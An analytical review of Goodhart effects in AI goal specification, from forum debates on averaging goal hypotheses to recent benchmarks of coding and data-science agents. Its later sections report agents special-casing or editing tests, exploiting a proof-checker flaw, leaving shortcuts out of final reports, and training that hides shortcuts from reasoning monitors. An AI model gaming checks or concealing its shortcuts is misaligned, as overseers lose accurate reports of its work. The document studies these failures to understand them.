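Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, asks why a mixture of hypotheses should be safe to optimise if none of the hypotheses in it is. An average of several slightly wrong goals is usually another slightly wrong goal. It may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski saw no reason to think it would never fail.

He also points out that a goal's weight doesn't guarantee it a share of the results. The weight only sets the rate at which the system will trade that goal against the others. In this made-up example, the true goal has the largest weight of the three:

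| Plan | True goal (weight 0.4) | Second goal (0.3) | Third goal (0.3) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Extreme | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

The system chooses the extreme plan, which achieves nothing that people wanted. If scores run from 0 to 1, the true goal is guaranteed to influence the choice only if its weight is above 1/2.

Armstrong replied that this threshold assumes a goal whose value is roughly proportional to the resources spent on it. If the extreme plan would make people lose something essential, it should score far below zero. At −5, the plan's average would be 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 = −1.4, and the compromise would win. Demski agreed that further assumptions were needed. He suggested that goals that fit the same data might overlap so much that a plan could not easily satisfy most of them while failing one, but he doubted that this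 would be enough.

A later *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, supports parts of both positions. An agent with ideal beliefs about how the proxy might be wrong can do no better than maximise the expected value of the goal. But a real agent has only an estimate of those beliefs, so the expected value it calculates is itself a proxy, and optimising it can bring Goodhart effects back. The team's simulations covered regressional effects, and Demski explicitly left causal ones aside.

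### When the uncertainty is about causes

In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Manheim addressed the causal case, arguing that combining metrics helps when someone has mistaken a correlate of the goal for a cause. He had been thinking about public policy, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) had already discussed how naive metrics can undermine the goals they are supposed to serve.

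His example is a system that equates human happiness with endorphins in the brain and fills the universe with drugged rats. If endorphins count for only half the score and the other half requires real satisfaction with life, the system may score well on both halves by producing satisfied people, who also have endorphins. It therefore won't necessarily fill half the universe with rats. Manheim conceded that this mistake is probably too bad for a mixture to fix.

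Demski answered with the example of a system that assigns equal probability to its goal being paperclips or staples. It could make an object that serves as both, but if that object has to be larger than a paperclip or staple, making only one may score better. Manheim accepted this in general but thought causal uncertainty was different. He argued that acting on a real cause of the goal should also raise the metrics that correlate with it, while manipulating one metric shouldn't raise the cause.

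A made-up example shows how much protection this gives. A school measures knowledge with k tests, and its AI system gives each test score a weight of 1/k. An hour of teaching raises every score by a. An hour spent leaking the questions for one test raises that score by b and leaves the others unchanged. The average therefore rises by a with teaching and by b/k with leaking, so the system prefers to teach only if

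a > b/k.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the results are:

| Number of tests | Gain from teaching | Gain from leaking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | leak |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | leak |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | teach |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | teach |

Leaking every test in turn doesn't change the comparison, because it takes k hours to raise the average by b. The comparison also stays the same if the school instead picks one test at random afterwards and counts only that score, because the expected gains are the same. This fits Manheim's view that random scoring and weighted scoring can probably fix the same mistakes.

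Teaching corresponds to Demski's object that is both paperclip and staple, and the inequality gives how efficient teaching must be. Manheim is right when manipulation takes a lot of effort, as it often does for people. He noted that a good enough set of metrics can make cheating take more thought than pursuing the real goal, but that this argument doesn't fully apply to AI. If the system can leak questions so quickly that b = 3, the school needs at least 16 tests.

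More tests don't help if one action manipulates every score. Suppose the system can edit the database that holds the scores, raising each by c per hour. The average also rises by c, so editing raises it more than teaching does whenever c is greater than a, regardless of k.

The inequality also leaves out the goal. If an hour of practice in test-taking technique raises every score by 0.3 and teaches nothing, the system chooses it over teaching. With a single test, the system leaks the questions, and with two or more it switches to the practice, so adding tests only replaces one useless action with another. Manheim's argument works only if the mixture includes some metrics connected to the goal in ways that nobody can game, and we can't identify those metrics from a list of correlated ones.

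### Forecasts and weights

So far, the system has correctly predicted that leaking one test leaves the other scores unchanged. If it forecasts from past correlations instead, the protection disappears. Suppose each pair of test scores has a correlation of 0.8, with all scores measured in standard deviations. The system then predicts that raising one score by 0.5 will raise each of the others by 0.4. With four tests, leaking one appears to raise the average by (0.5 + 3 × 0.4) ÷ 4 = 0.425, more than twice the gain from teaching. Even with a very large number of tests, the predicted gain stays above 0.4. A mixture of metrics can't replace a causal model, because the system needs a causal model to predict that leaking a test raises only that test's score.

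The same knowledge would help choose the weights. Suppose an hour of leaking a test raises its score by 0.5 for three of the four tests and by 3 for the fourth. With equal weights, the system gains 0.75 per hour by leaking the fourth. Weights inversely proportional to these increases are about 0.316 for each of the first three tests and 0.053 for the fourth. Leaking any test then gains only 0.158 per hour, so the system teaches instead.

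Armstrong's common-scale condition can have this effect. He warns that an averaging system puts most of its effort into whichever goals are easiest to satisfy, and proposes rescaling them. If the school divides each score by the highest value the system could reach in a fixed time, including through the leak, the weights are proportional to 1/b. But if the school calculates the highest value from ordinary students' records, it misses the leak and gives the fourth test too much weight.

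A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, similarly objected that his method covers uncertainty about which variables people value, but not actions that have perverse effects on variables already known to matter. The commenter also suggested that optimisation might change how those variables are related. Armstrong answered that a system would act more conservatively if it expected such a change and included it in the calculation. That is true, but the system needs a causal hypothesis to expect the change, like the ones about windmills slowing each other's wind.

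Manheim suggested testing his argument on random causal graphs. The system would control a random subset of the variables, and its metric would be correlated with a goal it couldn't observe. The experiment would compare a system that uses a single metric with one that is uncertain over several, some of which cause the goal and some of which the system can manipulate. He said he wasn't sure how to set this up, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. Ashton's barometer experiment used one hand-built structure and a fixed reward, so it doesn't show how a mixture would perform. Random graphs would also be an imperfect guide, because people usually choose metrics with some causal knowledge and go wrong by overlooking a particular way to manipulate them.

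### Letting any hypothesis stop the plan

Another commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* proposed that the system ask for clarification whenever a plan scores very badly under even one plausible goal. The list of plausible goals then doesn't have to include the true one, as long as every plan that people would veto scores very badly under at least one goal on the list. Similarly, as noted earlier, a false causal hypothesis can trigger the right warning.

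Demski worried that some plausible goals would be "out-voted" by the rest. As Demski described it, the hypotheses agree closely on familiar plans and vary much more on unfamiliar ones. A system searching for the highest average will therefore tend to end up among unfamiliar plans, where a plan can score extremely high under most goals and terribly under one. The commenter expected the system to ask a question then, because the answer would be valuable. Demski replied that no answer is valuable enough to justify doing anything to get it. A system that weighs the drawbacks of asking won't use a galaxy's resources to learn ever finer details of human preferences, or take people apart atom by atom to study them. Once the drawbacks of another question outweigh the possible value of its answer, the system goes back to maximising the average and may sacrifice a plausible goal.

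A strict veto avoids this by never weighing the objection against the gains, but the system may then do nothing. The commenter also suggested that before acting on an unusual idea, the system should try to invent a new hypothesis that fits all the data and predicts that the idea would be a disaster. This is too easy with causal hypotheses, because there is always a causal model that fits the data and predicts that an untried action would be useless. The system needs causal knowledge to decide which objections are plausible.

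The word "strongly" causes a different problem. If the phone lock teaches nothing, each student loses only 0.5, which may not count as a strong objection. A rule designed to prevent disasters can therefore allow a causal Goodhart effect that is merely wasteful. The commenter considered a more exact rule forbidding any plan with at least a 5% chance of falling below some minimum value, but disliked having to choose two arbitrary numbers. In the earlier lunch example, "real food" had a weight of 0.04, so this rule would still have allowed the weighted plastic sandwich.

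Demski mentioned one alternative that involves no halting, which is to raise each goal's score to the power of its weight and multiply the results. In the table of three goals, the extreme plan then scores 0 because it scores 0 on the true goal, and the compromise scores 0.55. He expected this rule to have problems too. One is that it protects a low-weight goal only when that goal's score is very close to zero. If the score of a goal with a weight of 0.04 falls from 1 to 0.01, the product falls by only about 17%.

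### Averaging or taking the minimum

A more cautious system could judge each plan by its lowest score under any goal hypothesis. In the school example, if all the scores start equal, leaking one test doesn't raise the lowest score, however large b is. But leaking every test in turn over k hours raises it by b, while teaching for k hours raises it by ka. The system therefore prefers to teach only if a > b/k, the same condition as for the average.

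The minimum does better when some tests are harder to leak than others. With three tests at b = 0.5 and one at b = 3, raising every score by 1 through leaks takes 2 + 2 + 2 + 1/3 hours, a rate of 0.158 per hour. The carefully chosen weights give the same rate, but the minimum works without choosing weights. If one test is impossible to leak, leaks alone cannot raise the minimum. Taking the minimum gives no protection against editing the database or practising test technique, because these raise every score at once.

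In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong argues against the minimum because it ignores how much one thing is worth relative to another. If a variable that should stay positive is already negative, the system will give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of fixing it. In the school, a system might let every other score fall nearly to the level of the worst one to raise that one slightly. Armstrong also imagines a trillion trillion variables, of which only one would cause harm if it went negative. A system that uses the minimum must protect all of them as though each were certain to matter.

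Armstrong's main argument is that any good reason for using a minimum is also information about what people value, and the designer can put it into the mixture. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* gives an example with 1,005 variables. People care about five known ones and 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. Some of the unknown variables are 40 times as hard to raise as the rest. When the goal is the average of the 105 variables that matter, the agent barely raises the harder ones. Armstrong then redefined the goal as the lowest of the 105 and had the agent maximise the expected value of that minimum. With 40 harder variables, the chance that at least one matters is about 99%, so the agent raises them all. The agent still averages over its uncertainty, but each hypothesis now includes the fact that neglecting one important variable can ruin the result.

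Armstrong admitted that he had put more work into his mixture than into the minimum he compared it with, and that the minimum might be safer in practice if people are bad at describing trade-offs. Neither method helps if an important variable is missing. An AI whose goals include only world GDP and human survival will give no weight to happiness, however it combines those two goals.

A comment on the post describes a case where the minimum seems right. A vehicle has to cross ground where an opponent has placed a limited number of landmines to do the most damage. If the driver can't predict the opponent, it makes sense to plan for the worst placement, because the opponent will have looked for it. The school has a similar problem if students or teachers try to game the tests. They will look for the test that is easiest to leak, so an average based on how often people leaked tests in the past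 will underestimate the danger.

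## Do present-day AI agents notice when raising a measure will not serve the goal?

In 2017, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of a causal Goodhart effect. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, now provide many. Programmers usually check an agent's code with tests, which run the code on some input and compare the result with an expected answer. The goal is a program that follows its specification, and the proxy is the number of tests it passes. An agent can raise that number by improving the program, but it can also edit the tests, or special-case them by adding a line that returns the expected answer for one test's exact input. The program then passes more tests without being any better, which is metric manipulation in the terms of the 2018 diagrams.

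Raising a measure without serving the goal is a form of reward hacking. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations. An agent might do this because it doesn't notice that raising the proxy won't serve the goal, or it might notice and do it anyway. A better detector would help only in the first case.

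### Tests that correct code cannot pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed *ImpossibleBench* to expose these shortcuts. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the specification. In one task, a function has to count certain integers. The correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Correct code fails this test, so any program that passes violates the specification. Agents had instructions to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

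When one expected answer in each task's tests was altered, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on short algorithm problems. Hiding the tests reduced shortcuts to nearly zero but made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but not from writing code that special-cased them.

Other results vary just as widely. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 took shortcuts in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. In the second set, the model could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to manipulate.

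### What the agents recognised

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, examined what agents wrote while they worked. They gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one function had to recognise palindromes regardless of case and punctuation, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Each model completed 120 episodes, some with added pressure or a notice that a person would review the changes. Two AI judges read the reasoning, code and final report from every episode in which a model took a shortcut, and the researchers counted a finding only if both judges agreed.

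| Model | Episodes with a shortcut, out of 120 | Reasoning recognised the conflict | Report explained it clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 91 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 82 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 78 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – |

In their reasoning, the agents recognised the conflict in 454 of the 467 episodes with a shortcut (97%). Perfect recognition could therefore have changed the outcome in at most 13 episodes. The number may be smaller, because GPT-5.6 and Gemini provide only summaries of their reasoning. In about a third of the episodes, the agent called its own approach a hack, hard-coding or cheating, and in about a third it considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice.

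The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 episodes, but they don't always behave this way. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Sonnet 5.5 special-cased 39 of 180 on a different set of impossible tasks. Neither Claude model mentioned any of its special cases while working, but both admitted all of them when asked for a final report.

Researchers can also ask a model what the user would want. After o3 planned to copy the grader's answer instead of computing its own, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that its shortcut was what the user intended, so it didn't always recognise when its plan departed from that intention. An answer given afterwards also doesn't prove that the model considered the question before it made the plan.

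A model that knows the right answer to such a question may not act on it. In written dilemmas about work, GPT-5.6 chose the honest option all 200 times, but it took the shortcut in 86% of Ozer and Nti's coding episodes. METR tried reminding o3 of the user's intention on one task. The model planned a shortcut in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when told to use only methods the designer likely intended, according to results reproduced in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Each prompt had 20 runs, so the increase from 16 to 19 could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reminder helped.

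### From recognising a conflict to flagging it

Ozer and Nti gave the agent ambiguous instructions. They told it to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Two goal hypotheses fit these instructions, "follow the specification" and "pass every test", and they conflict only on the faulty test. A learner using elimination would flag that test and ask about it. Most of the agents noticed the conflict but chose "pass every test" without asking.

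A short answer would have settled whether the specification or the tests took priority. In another 280 episodes, Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification took priority, that they should leave a contradictory test failing, and that they could report the conflict. No agent took the shortcut, and in 279 episodes the agent reported the conflict. Under the original instructions, the five models that took shortcuts had taken them in 88% of matching episodes. The new instructions both resolved the ambiguity and allowed the agent to leave a test failing, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

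Clear instructions may work less well on larger tasks. On short problems with tests that contradicted one another, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's rate of shortcuts from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt. On the software projects, stricter instructions reduced it only from 66% to 54%.

Agents did better there when they had an easy way to stop. Normally, an agent that failed the tests received feedback and had to keep working. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These agents already had instructions to stop and explain a flawed test, so the improvement probably came from letting the flag end the task.

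Even copies of one model can respond differently after noticing the same flaw. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. The researchers told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the proof-checking software, and news of it spread through a shared library. Sixty-two agents never noticed the flaw, 24 refused to use it, and 9 used it deliberately. The other 5 resisted at first but gave in after seeing others make faster progress. In total, 14 of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw used it. Some of those that refused reported the others.

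Detection and response need separate tests because a system may represent both goals, correctly predict that an action serves only one, and still act without asking. More goal hypotheses or a better causal model wouldn't fix this. Designers also have to make stopping possible and train the system to stop when it should.

An agent also has to flag the conflict early enough for someone to act on it. Kimi K3 took the shortcut in 83 episodes but explained the conflict clearly in 70 of its final reports. Such reports are useful for code because a person can read them and reject the code before anyone uses it. But if the study app system locked every student's phone and then reported the conflict, the report would come too late to prevent the harm.

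### Doubts that the reasoning leaves out

Much of this evidence depends on agents writing down what they have noticed, and training can make them less likely to do so. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses a small training run, separate from any production model, to estimate the effect of training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

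Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning of a model that takes a shortcut in half its runs and never mentions one it didn't take. If the model leaves out 11.2% of its shortcuts, a run whose reasoning mentions no shortcut still has a 10% chance of containing one (0.112 ÷ 1.112). If it leaves out 36.4%, the chance is 27% (0.364 ÷ 1.364). So a model's not stating any doubt is only weak evidence that it has none, especially if training has acted on its written reasoning.

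### Shortcuts in the data

An agent can discover a contradictory test by comparing it with the specification, without predicting what its action will cause. That prediction is the harder part of detecting a causal Goodhart effect, and *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing it. The agents build models that predict a value from data, and they can see their models' scores on a public test set. Each task contains a shortcut that improves the public score but fails on new data.

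In a made-up version of one of these tasks, an agent has to predict students' marks from their school records. Each student appears several times with nearly the same records, and some of these entries are in the training set and others in the public test set. A mark is the sum of a part the records can predict, a part specific to the student, and noise. The first two parts each have a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

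| Method | Typical error on the public test | Typical error on new students |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from the records | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Look up the student's other marks | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The lookup appears ten times as accurate, but it has no entry for a new student, so it can only predict the overall average. For methods that learn from the records, the public score is a good measure of how well they will predict new students' marks. The agent breaks this relationship by choosing the lookup. To anticipate the failure, the agent has to understand why the lookup scores well and predict that the reason won't apply to new students.

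Prasad and colleagues tested seven agents, and AI judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as shortcuts. The rate was 82.5% in the task that resembles the student example and 16.3% in a task with random labels, where the honest answer was that nothing could be predicted.

In runs where the judges agreed that an agent had used a shortcut, another AI judge found signs of awareness at least 88% of the time for six of the seven agents. However, "awareness" included describing the shortcut as a successful strategy. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this in 77.9% of its runs with a shortcut and explicitly questioned whether the method was valid in only 1.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 43.2% and 34.7%. Many agents knew how they were getting a high score but didn't say that the score wouldn't carry over to new data. Some may not have predicted this failure, and others may have predicted it without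 writing it down.

Ignorance can't explain most of the shortcuts, though. In half the runs, the instructions warned agents about duplicates, overlapping entities and similar problems, which gave them much of the knowledge they needed. The shortcut rate was 60.2% without these warnings and 54.0% with them. GPT-5.4's rate fell much more, from 62.2% to 37.8%.

Another, more charitable explanation is that the instructions named the lowest error on the public test as the goal, so an agent without the warning could reasonably have thought it was doing what the researchers wanted. It couldn't check, because the instructions told agents never to pause and ask whether to continue.

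### Asking about incomplete instructions

Other benchmarks measure how agents handle instructions that leave something out. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or producing a report from access logs. They wrote a complete version of each task and six others in which the goal, the context or a constraint was ambiguous or missing. They tested five models with four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

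When the goal was unclear, the task completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. Some of these runs ended with the agent asking for information, which was sensible, although the researchers sent no replies. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. The agents finished the work but broke a rule that the user cared about. Measuring only task completion would have missed almost all of this harm.

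Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped. For each run in which an agent asked something, they replaced the result with that agent's average on the complete version of the same task. This recovered some of the unfinished work but left most constraint violations in place. This suggests that agents usually broke constraints without asking anything first, perhaps because they didn't suspect the constraints existed.

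Research agents, which search for documents and write long reports, have similar difficulties. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares 176 real queries with the more detailed versions that researchers wrote after seeing an agent's first answer. The added details were mostly the scope of the question, technical terms, and preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from benchmark questions and tested three agents on them. The agents often failed to notice that a question was incomplete, and when they did notice, they often continued without asking.

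The agents' reports met users' needs less well because they answered a different question from the one the user had in mind. The citations still supported the claims about as often as before, so someone who judged a report by its citations would not have noticed the problem.

Training can make agents better at asking for clarification. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including those where the instructions were already complete. The second figure matters because an agent could reach 100% on the first by always asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) mentions another benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises agents for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should.

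AM-Bench and the tests by Wen and colleagues cover cases where the user has information that the agent lacks. Neither has a category for cases where the user states the goal clearly but nobody knows which action will achieve it. In BAITBENCH, agents must predict whether a method will work on new data, but they can't ask questions.

A test of both abilities could use the study app. Researchers would tell the agent that the school wants students to know more, and give it records that fit several causal structures. The agent could lock every phone, ask the head teacher, or run a small trial, and its score would depend on what the students later knew. Asking whether the school wants knowledge or app use would not improve the score, because the agent has already been told. To do well, it would have to recognise that it doesn't know what the lock will do, and find out before locking every phone.
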